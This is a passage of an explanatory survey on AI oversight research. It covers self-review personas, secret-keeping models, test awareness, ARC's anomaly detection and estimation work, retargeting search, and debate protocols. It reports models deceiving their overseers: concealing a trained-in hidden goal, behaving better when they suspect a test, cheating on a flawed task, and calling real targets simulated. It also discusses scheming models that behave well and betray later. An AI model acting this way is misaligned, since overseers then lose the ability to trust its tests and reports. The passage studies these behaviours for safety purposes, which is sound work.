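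In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readings. Removing the corresponding states largely undid the improvement. This supports the idea that the model uses the same states for both reports and silent reasoning. It also means that training a model's reports can change the states they describe, so we can't use a report that becomes accurate in this way to learn what the model was like before.

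### A second persona that reviews the first

Dietz and colleagues train a model to review its own replies. They add a small set of weights that stays switched off while the model answers a user. After the reply, they switch the weights on and insert a marker and an instruction, and the model writes a review ending in "pass" or "fail". The added weights can't affect the original reply, so developers can train the reviewer to flag problems as readily as they like without making the assistant's replies worse.

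Training requires correct reviews, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. Claude invents tasks and gives each one two sets of background instructions, one neutral and one that encourages a fault, for instance by telling the model not to upset the user whose essay it is assessing. Claude then compares the model's two replies, knowing which instructions produced which. Dietz and colleagues gave Claude this extra information because a reviewer trained on reviews that anyone could write from a single reply would probably learn to imitate an outside reader. But Claude still sees only text, so it has to infer whether the model was aware of the fault.

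The main test used a copy of the assistant with a hidden goal that four teams had audited. It exploits made-up flaws in reward models, and its developers trained it never to admit this. The table gives the share of exploitative replies each reviewer flagged and the share of clean replies it passed:

| Reviewer | Exploitative replies flagged | Clean replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, no added weights | 0% | 100% |
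| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Second persona, added weights active while it rereads the conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Second persona, added weights active only after the reply | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The persona's training data contained none of the flaws, but its reviews often named the right one, such as a supposed preference for country populations in brackets. When asked about its habits in other languages in an otherwise empty conversation, it wrote that it asks German speakers for tips.

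This shows that the persona can bring out knowledge the model had learned to deny, but it is weaker evidence that the persona reports what caused a particular reply. Because the model had learned about the flaws in training, the persona could read the finished reply, notice the bracketed population and recognise the flaw. The better of the two personas in the table also rereads the conversation with the added weights on, so its activations differ slightly from those that produced the reply. The persona that reads the original activations did worse.

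Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the reviews depend on self-knowledge by pairing replies with the wrong background instructions and seeing how much accuracy dropped. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma model trained and tested on its own replies, and by 4.5 points for the same model trained and tested on replies from a Qwen model. The 4.5-point drop can't reflect Gemma's memory of its own reasoning, because Gemma never wrote those replies. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge, but this is a rough estimate because the two sets of replies may differ in other ways.

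The persona generalized well to most kinds of fault it had not trained on. On a Qwen model, its accuracy on new topics was 90.6%, compared with 81.0% for linear probes. The exception was invented statistics, which it detected very badly without specific training. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case the persona would have no known falsehood to report.

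### Models trained to keep a secret

Concealment is easiest to study when researchers know the secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge and deny having it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it.
- One follows an extra instruction that appears in the prompt in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols.
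- One gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers tested each model on tasks it could do well only by using its secret, and confirmed that it had learned the secret. A smaller model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret, with or without various methods to help it.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the most effective methods used only the model's input and output text. One starts the assistant's reply with words like "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. Another has the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. With these methods, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They worked much less well for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, though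 asking for it in another language helped.

Methods that read the activations also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without recalling the secret, so the activations during a refusal often don't contain it. This is a reason to read a model's activations during tasks that require the secret knowledge, as well as when it answers questions about it.

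The study also shows how easily a test can make a method look better than it is. In an earlier version, the researchers trained the models on little besides their secrets, which left many traces in the activations. Reading the activations for the secret word seemed far more effective then than it did after the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Even the final models may be too easy a test, because a person might discover their secrets just by talking to them for long enough. A secret that forms gradually over a model's whole training could be harder to find.

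Developers can also train models to admit their faults. Dietz and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which a model gets a separate reward for an honest confession after its main answer, so that admitting a fault doesn't reduce its reward for the task. Other researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes and found that they then also admitted hidden goals. Anthropic's November 2025 study of honesty training and lie detection found that training for honesty in ordinary chat can also improve self-reports. These results are encouraging for cases where a model conceals something or answers to please. But a judge can reward a confession correctly only if the judge can tell whether it is true. Where nobody can tell, the reward again favours whatever sounds true.

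### Asking for the answer a better judge would want

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* varies the quality of oversight by adding to each training example a description of whoever is rewarding the answer. When the trained model is used, the prompt describes a better judge than any in training.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on slanted political articles, labelled from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked it for articles with the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. An AI grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

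The other experiment is closer to the problem of pleasing answers. A model had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition was right. If the answer was wrong, contradicting the user earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned s, a number that stood for how much the judge liked agreement. The prompt described this tendency. During training s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and in the final test the prompt described a judge with s = 0. The table shows the results, in percent:

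| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the judge | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6 | 73.8 |

The 21.6% average combines six training runs that learned to follow the description with three that went on agreeing with users. The task was also easier than its motivation suggests. Anyone can check an addition, and whenever s was below 1, contradicting a wrong answer already earned more reward than agreeing, so the model had practice being honest with mildly strict judges before it encountered the strictest one. Neither experiment tests something the model knows and its judges don't, so the method remains untested on latent knowledge. The Alignment Research Center's counterexamples also suggest that a model asked to satisfy an ideal judge might simulate a very careful person.

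### When the model suspects a test

All these methods depend on tests, which are informative only if the model behaves roughly the same way outside them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Mythos 5 had rarely raised that possibility in the simulated security challenges that followed the July incident.

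Anthropic's descriptions of activations also showed signs of unstated suspicion of being tested in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, 26% of runs on a set of coding problems, and under 1% of real conversations. Invented thoughts in the descriptions could inflate these numbers, but the difference between tests and real use would be hard to explain if the descriptions were only noise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

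Suppose a model behaves well in 100 test runs. If those runs are representative of real use, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 3% of the time. But if it suspected a test in 96 of them, and always behaves well when it does, only the other four runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. With four good runs, we can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than 53% of the time in those conditions.

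A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always change its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar decisions during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would otherwise respect.

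A small experiment on a newer model fits this explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line tells the model both that it is being tested and what the objective is, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The result is tentative and comes from a couple of days' work. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a different task whose scoring had real flaws, so its good behaviour in obvious traps may not extend to less obvious ones.

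Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the internal states of Mythos 5.2. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, they connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, or even in which direction. One way to measure the effect is to remove the model's suspicion and see how its behaviour changes. The J-lens researchers suppressed states such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise kept hidden. Suppressing these states could also disturb other things, so attributing the whole change to lost suspicion would require a control with unrelated states of similar strength.

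Test awareness can also serve as an excuse for bad behaviour, as it did when Mythos 5 called its targets simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

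## Explaining behaviour from the weights instead of translating thoughts

A model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, and a reporter trained on human answers may only imitate people. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid both problems by explaining how a network's weights produce its behaviour. People wouldn't have to understand the explanation, because a computer would use it to check whether a familiar output has a different cause than usual, or to estimate how often the network would do something it never did in testing.

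The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) named a version of this idea as its top candidate. Christiano writes in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, that ARC had since moved almost entirely to this approach.

### Why the camera normally shows a diamond

Suppose the owner of the vault has a set of training scenes in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. In the predictor's forecasts for these scenes, millions of pixels all form a diamond, the cameras show it consistently from different angles, and it hardly changes over time. Something in the weights must produce this specific, shared pattern. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras record light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

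Mechanistic anomaly detection uses such an explanation in three steps:

1. Find out why the predicted footage usually shows the diamond in the training scenes.
2. Take a new plan whose predicted footage also shows the diamond, and check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
3. If it doesn't, flag the plan. Nobody needs to know what would happen instead.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the usual explanation fails. The picture is stable only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Tampering with the camera breaks a different step in the explanation, because the camera no longer records light from the pedestal. Christiano argues that even a perfect replica would count as an anomaly. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but in this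 case a huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

In general, let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as 1 if the diamond appears and 0 if it doesn't, and let E[f] be its average over the training data. For a new input x\*, the method estimates how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in training. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model can process an ordinary input in an unusual way. For example, a model might answer honestly in training only because this helps it get deployed, and later start to lie. ARC hopes to detect this change because the model's answers would then depend on its strategy as well as its beliefs.

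This approach needs no labelled answers from people, so there are none for a human simulator to copy. But it needs a definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have. Proof is too strict, because nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that the objects in its predictions will persist. ARC wanted what it calls heuristic explanations, which are closer to the rough probabilistic arguments mathematicians use when they have no proof.

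### Gliders between two sensors

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a simple case. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square right and one square down every four steps. Scientists who don't know the rules of the game have two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive.

Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists train a model that reproduces these readings. Inside, it fills a grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps. To explain the excess, one can reason about the model as follows:

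1. Treat all cells as independent. The rules then imply that about 5% are alive after one step and 0.75% after two. This argument makes the sensors independent too, so it explains none of the excess.
2. Add a specific chain of events. The chance that the five cells of a glider appear at a given place at the start is about 0.004%.
3. Since few cells stay alive, a glider on the right diagonal will probably meet nothing on its way.
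4. It therefore passes A and, 100 steps later, B.

The new estimate is 0.004% of steps, which is 40 times the rate for independent sensors but less than half the true rate. It leaves out gliders that form later and underestimates the debris in their way. Still, whenever the pattern occurs, a program can check the argument's two conditions, that the five cells appeared and that nothing blocked them. If both are true, a glider caused the pattern.

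A fuller explanation would include rarer causes, such as an acorn, a small pattern that grows for a long time and might set off both sensors. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors and acorns explain the rest. The scientists accept any explanation that covers at least 99.9% of the correlation in training, and they flag a new case if any accepted explanation fails to cover it. An explanation without acorns still covers 99.99%, so they flag a case caused by an acorn. Every accepted explanation has to include gliders, so they don't flag cases caused by gliders. In the vault, the same rule would flag tampering even if tampering had a small probability in the training scenes.

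The rule fails if people can divide an explanation however they like. Every new case has some rare feature, such as a particular combination of live cells far away. Someone could always drop "gliders that appear when those cells are alive" from the explanation, still account for nearly all of the correlation, and flag the case. ARC hopes to prevent this by letting people remove only parts that the original explanation already contained.

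### When a good defence looks like tampering

A glider gun is a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. The explanation above covers only gliders that appear by chance at the start, so the method would flag the gun's gliders even though they are real. Similarly, if nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, a new defence against a thief would be an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera, and the method would flag it even though the diamond is still in the vault.

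ARC's proposed remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its safety causes normal readings on both the camera and the plate, whether no thief came or the defence stopped one. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading separately. The method would look for the latest common cause of the two normal readings and accept a new case if they still share that cause. ARC was unsure whether this could work, because it depends on details of explanations that nobody had settled.

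### Looking for Bob among the outliers

Experiments so far have used much simpler methods. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger and colleagues paired generated stories with questions and measurements that could be wrong. Detectors could learn from trusted examples, whose measurements were known to be correct, and then had to recognise false measurements in other examples. The benchmark let researchers compare methods on a small version of the vault problem.

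Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to detect when a model was making mistakes it had been trained to make. The model was trained to answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. With only two names, a detector could succeed by noticing that the name wasn't Alice, so the researchers used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. Detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then were tested on hard questions with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. In a comparison on Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection easier on only one task and often made it much harder.

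The best detector measured how far a new set of activations lay from the normal ones, giving extra weight to the direction in which the test data varied unusually. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every detector averaged below 0.8, with many close to chance. The best detector also used unlabelled test data, including Bob's questions, which someone trying to catch the first dangerous case would not have.

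On Mistral, this detector had an AUROC of 0.926 even on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers were the same. This is encouraging because the aim is to detect when the same output has a different cause. However, the detector may have responded to the kind of name rather than to how the model reached its answer.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also tested measurements closer to ARC's idea, which estimate how much the answer would change if parts of the activations were replaced. These did not consistently beat methods that use only the activations. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, detection worked well mainly where the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart compared with the overall spread. The averages were closer together in Llama, even though it still clearly behaved differently for Bob. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and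 gave the work lower priority.

These detectors' failures show that a model can learn a second way of answering without producing activations that stand out statistically. The failures are not evidence against ARC's full proposal, because none of the detectors explains a model's behaviour.

### Estimating without trusting samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also mostly set aside anomaly detection. An ARC researcher admitted in June 2026 that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Outside ARC, awestover's *MAD Agenda* proposes some concrete conjectures to prove or refute. ARC is concentrating on the earlier problem of finding explanations, which it judges by how well they predict what a network does.

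The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on a sample of inputs. This assumes that the network behaves similarly on untested inputs, which would be false of a deceptive model. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it does not make this assumption about the network or any part of it. The June account acknowledges that this is not yet a clear definition and gives an example from number theory.

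The problem is to estimate what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors. Let λ(i) be 1 if i has an even number of them, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Then λ(10) = 1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. We want the average

S = (1/2³⁰) · Σ λ(i), summed over all i from 1 to 2³⁰.

Suppose we factor 1,000 random numbers, scoring each 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 520 score 1 and 480 score −1, the total is 40. The estimated average over all the numbers is then 40/1,000 = 0.04, which means an estimated 52% of them have an even number of prime factors.

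A mechanistic estimate assumes that λ is 1 about half the time, and that knowing its value for one number doesn't help us predict its value for another. So before we factor anything, our estimate of S is 0. Factoring a number replaces only our guess for that number, so afterwards the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The estimated fraction of numbers for which λ is 1 is still almost exactly 50%.

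If λ behaves like independent coin tosses, the true average S will typically be within about 1/√(2³⁰) ≈ 0.00003 of zero. The typical error of a sample of 1,000 is about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03, roughly a thousand times larger. But if 60% of the numbers had an even number of prime factors, S would be 0.2. Sampling would soon reveal this, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near 0. ARC holds that there would be some reason for the imbalance, and that adding this reason to the estimate would correct it.

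Mathematicians had already proved the first assumption. According to the June account, the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

### Random networks first

ARC conjectures that this can be done for neural networks. Its matching sampling principle states that for any architecture and level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture.

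The main result so far is an ARC algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The algorithm uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs. It needs less computation than sampling to reach the same average error across random weights.

The method is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution, starting with its mean and variance. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, computes those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ from two independent normal inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then z has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and a standard formula gives an average output of about 0.40 without running the unit on any inputs.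 In deeper layers the distributions are no longer exactly normal, so greater accuracy requires tracking more cumulants.

Unlike random weights, trained weights contain the structure that makes a network useful or dangerous. When the estimate for a trained network is far off, ARC assumes there is a structural reason and wants to give that reason to the estimator as "advice". This part of the plan is at an early stage. The June account says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

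### Watching the structure form

It may be impossible to recover the structure from finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that any program can be rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights hid its algorithm this well, studying them would reveal nothing beyond the network's behaviour.

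ARC therefore plans to watch the whole training process and record each new piece of structure in the weights as advice for the estimator. Suppose the model learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer. The advice would include that fact, so the estimator should predict the harm from a plan that uses these chemicals, even if no human knows about it. Developers would then estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe and train it to reduce that number, without waiting for it to misbehave in a test.

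### Objections from a former colleague

David Matolcsi, who used to work on this research at ARC, published a detailed critique in 2025. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but not for the usual reason. He expects false alarms in much more ordinary cases too, perhaps whenever a robber brings a new type of drill.

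ARC agreed that false alarms were a problem and suggested removing half of the AI's actions and checking whether the cameras still agree. Half-finished tampering looks inconsistent, since one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. If the AI is honest, the diamond may be stolen, but all the cameras will agree about it. Matolcsi replied that an honest AI might be protecting the cameras from a robber who wants to tamper with them. Removing half of its actions would leave some cameras unprotected, and the inconsistent picture would look like tampering by the AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

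A scheming model that always does whatever will gain it the most power may behave well in training and betray people later for the same reason. If a detector's definition of "the usual reason" is broad enough to avoid false alarms, it might miss the betrayal.

Matolcsi is also pessimistic about estimating very rare events. In *Low Probability Estimation*, a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt has three properties, each of which appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is (2/10,000)³, or eight in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher, so the answer depends on the world as well as on the model. ARC replied that the estimate only has to be as well informed as the model, but after a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not say what that meant.

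In the June account, which makes a clearer division, ARC now accepts that facts about the inputs, such as how often people ask for help with homework, have to come from samples. Only the model needs a mechanistic explanation, because training may have shaped it to fool people, while nothing has shaped the ordinary world to do so. This answers part of the objection, though ARC had spent little time on the details.

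Estimating the probability of rare outputs does not help with a model that waits for a signal nobody can produce in advance. In an old example of Christiano's, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. In any set of test inputs, that signal would be so improbable that the error in the estimate would exceed the probability of the dangerous behaviour. Experimental results have also been modest. The Alignment Research Center reports that on small language models, its method for estimating rare outputs beat simple sampling but did not beat methods that search for inputs triggering those outputs.

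### Christiano's two bets

In August 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. *Returning to ARC* presents the research as a backup in case current ways of aligning and controlling AI stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, to which Christiano gives a 20–30% chance. The plan depends on two bets:

- Every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually managed to explain almost every surprising result they have found.
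- Finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If so, a training process that can produce a capable network could also produce an explanation of it. Christiano puts this at "less than 50-50".

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. Those goals are to explain trained networks automatically and efficiently, to do so for networks trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about behaviour that sampling can't answer. If the approach fails, Christiano thinks there is a good chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. In the discussion after the announcement, ARC conceded that it could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

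If it succeeded, this approach would give people probabilities rather than a readable account of what a model thinks. For example, an estimator for a chess program would give a lower probability of winning in games where the program wasn't trying to win, but it would never report that the program wasn't trying. Developers could similarly ask for the probability that investigating an incident would uncover something terrible, which should rise if the model began to seize power. But a capable enough model might leave nothing for the investigators to find. According to the discussion, ARC would still have to cover that case by defining good outcomes in terms of what causes people's observations rather than the observations themselves.

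## What follows if no faithful account can be extracted

Christiano expects ARC to fall short of its most ambitious goals, and no method yet gives a faithful account of everything a large network believes and wants. People may therefore have to decide how to use powerful models without one, and their options depend partly on why extraction failed.

### Four ways to fail

A network may have no unified world model or utility function. The transformers trained on taxi routes apparently had no coherent map of the city, and a language model might have many small preferences that each apply to one kind of task. A faithful account of such a network would be a long list of habits, and people would have to predict its behaviour case by case.

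Even if a network has a unified model, the evidence may fit several accounts of it. This happens with tiny logic networks and with the rewards behind an agent's choices. People can still rely on whatever the competing accounts agree on.

Extraction may also take too much computation. Suppose explaining a small network takes 1% as much computation as training it, and each tenfold increase in training computation multiplies the computation needed for the explanation by 30. After five such increases, the explanation takes more than twice as much computation as the training. A developer might still extract an explanation before a few crucial decisions, or use a smaller model that people can explain.

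The most dangerous possibility is that the structure is hidden. The weights might hide the network's algorithm as effectively as an obfuscated program hides its own, or training might have rewarded activations that look harmless to the available tools. A reading could then be reassuring but wrong, and people could use the same tools for years without learning more.

Behaviour can help show whether an agent has a world model. An agent that reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals must have one, so if researchers can't find it, their search is probably at fault. If a few detours ruin the agent's performance, it is more likely to be using a patchwork of shortcuts. There is no equally good test for a utility function, because a model that imitates a consistent character would also choose coherently.

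When several accounts fit the evidence, researchers can look for a new input or intervention for which the accounts predict different results. If none exists, more computation won't show which account is faithful. If the problem is instead that extraction takes too much computation, it would work on small networks and require steadily more computation on larger ones.

To study hiding, researchers can plant the same secret in two models and train one of them to pass the auditors' tests. If both models still act on the secret but auditors can find it only in the model without that training, the training has hidden it. However, this covers only the kinds of hiding that researchers think to create. In a real model, researchers might not be able to tell hidden structure from structure that just takes a lot of work to find, since in both cases they keep searching without a result.

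### What people would lose

Without a faithful account, people can't judge a plan by what the model knows about the plan's consequences. Christiano and colleagues imagine AIs building a complicated factory in Tanzania. If people couldn't tell whether the factory made tiny drones meant to kill them, they would have to trust the AIs or try to outwit them indefinitely.

People also couldn't certify a model's goals by inspecting it. Even with tools that could find convincing evidence of a harmful goal, finding none would prove little unless inspectors knew they hadn't missed anything. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a network would be enough.

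A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that even a complete explanation could certify a model as aligned with human intentions. Following an instruction literally may be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, depending on facts that are not in the model. The commenter accepts that an explanation could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system used data it should not have. If no faithful account can be extracted, the main loss is therefore assurance about these narrower properties, since certifying that a model has good values might never have been possible.

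### Pointing a model's search at a new goal

People would also lose the chance to change a model's goal directly. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this retargeting the search. Wentworth makes two assumptions. The model must have an internal concept for a suitable goal, such as "what the user intends", and it must have a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to achieve whatever goal it receives. People would then:

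1. Find the concept, or express the intended goal in terms of the model's own concepts.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at the concept.

Developers would probably have to repeat this during training, so that the model did not become capable while pursuing the wrong goal. If it worked, it would no longer matter that a model can learn a different goal from the one they meant to teach. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

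Commenters mainly questioned whether trained models search in this way. One gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised methods for judging who is winning. Someone could set the search to maximise the number of pawns the program ever has, but its methods for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. A retargeted model might therefore be much less capable than its competitors.

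Wentworth answered a similar objection by arguing that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. A search through a maze, for example, can estimate the remaining distance to any destination by ignoring the walls. Wentworth also expects a search process to call itself to solve smaller problems, so people would need to retarget only the outermost search. The commenter who raised the objection found this design plausible but still expected real systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to their training.

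There is little evidence that trained networks contain the kind of search Wentworth's proposal needs. *Searching for Goals*, which the proposal inspired, found no such search in its experiment on a toy agent. Wentworth suggests that a system without a retargetable search may also be less dangerous. That is possible, but a system with a large collection of specialised skills could also do a great deal of harm.

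### Relying on behaviour and partial readings

Partial readings are of little use for retargeting, but they can still help people detect danger. Developers could monitor the model with a probe, which takes little compute, have another model read the written reasoning when the probe flags something, and test the model's behaviour before release. If three such checks each miss 30% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, only 2.7% of these actions get past all three, but if they all miss the same actions, 30% do.

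*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a related change of direction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had aimed for a nearly complete explanation of how networks work, but was disappointed with its progress. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had predicted that probes built on their features would work better on unfamiliar data. The probes mostly didn't, though the autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

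The team now chooses tasks with measurable results on current models, such as finding a goal that other researchers have planted, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

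A very incomplete understanding was therefore enough to show that a test result was misleading. But the 8% may not be the model's true rate, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this programme favours methods that outperform alternatives that ignore a model's internals, so the methods it favours need not produce understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post argues that people can rarely foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and doubts that Newton or Darwin could have.

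The greater danger is that methods that work on today's tasks may not work on more capable models. DeepMind's team acknowledges this, giving the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. A model that recognised tests and controlled what it wrote could also defeat several checks at once, so the checks would no longer fail independently.

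### Using only plans that people can check

The owner of the vault could refuse any plan that nobody understood, however good the predicted footage looked. This would rule out many useful plans unless AI could help people check them. In debate, which researchers proposed in 2018, two AIs argue about an answer and a person judges. One debater divides a claim into smaller claims, the other chooses one to dispute, and they continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to assess.

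The method has a serious weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can construct a long argument containing a mistake that the honest debater can't find, even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is false. Suppose the argument rests on 1,000 plausible subclaims, one of which is false, and the dishonest debater defends the false one with another 1,000, one of which is also false. An honest debater who has to guess has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the false subclaim both times. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the time needed to refute such an argument can grow exponentially even when the time needed to produce it does not.

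*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the second debater, the estimator, assign a probability to each subclaim rather than having to find the mistake. The first debater, the prover, then picks a probability and argues that it is too high or too low. An honest estimator can beat any incorrect argument, but a correct argument may also fail unless it is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change its conclusion.

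In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose one debater, Alice, defends a statistical assumption in a research paper. Everyone agrees to accept it if most of 99 earlier papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims are false. The other debater, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one.

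If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, Alice therefore loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. This seems reasonable when the evidence is fallible human judgment.

The debate can continue in the same way inside each claim. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, he has a 1 in 64 chance (1/4³) of reaching a false claim that the judge can recognise. Repeating the debate 191 times gives him a 95% chance of doing so at least once. To check everything, the judge would have to assess 99³ claims, almost a million.

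The saving disappears when every step is essential. If a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims all being true, one false subclaim makes it false, and Bob may have only a 1% chance of picking the false one. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses only human judgments and no further information about how people make them. An owner who accepts only robust arguments must therefore reject some good plans that depend on long chains of delicate reasoning.

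Debate also needs judges who learn from it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured judges' beliefs beforehand to separate the effect of debate from prior knowledge. People's judgments improved, especially when they started with low confidence. Weaker language models did not improve in most settings, and some became less accurate. These results are encouraging for important cases that people judge themselves, but less so if AI has to judge most cases. Advanced AI might also learn to exploit people's biases.

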